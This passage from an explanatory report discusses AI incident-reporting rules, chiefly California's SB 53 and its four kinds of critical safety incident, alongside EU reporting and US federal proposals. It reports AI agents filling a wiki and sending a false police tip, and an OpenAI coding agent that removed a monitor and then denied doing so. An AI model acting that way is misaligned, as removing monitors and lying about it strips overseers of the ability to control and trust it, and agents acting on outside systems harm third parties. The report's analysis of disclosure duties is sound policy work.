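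These reports go to the authorities, not the public. The Next Web points out that an agent-filled wiki doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. OpenAI nevertheless sent the Commission a report about it. A laboratory could therefore meet its reporting duty without telling the people its agents affected, so it still needs its own rule for informing them.

### California's SB 53 and federal proposals

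California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it covers the largest laboratories but not a retailer that uses their models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

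The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

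The wiki posts and the false police tip injured nobody, and Johnston told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like OpenAI's. The fourth category could matter more for agents that evade oversight. When OpenAI's coding agent removed a monitor and denied it, the deception took place during ordinary work, not in a test. The developer is the first to judge whether the deception also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

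OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. This is a legal category, and a company that told people only about incidents within it would leave out most of those in which its agents affect someone else's systems.

No US legislation required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident when Nolan reported on it in September. Representative Greg Casar and other members of Congress want stricter federal rules for AI companies, but these are still proposals. A company can prepare for them, but its incident procedure should list them separately from its current legal duties.
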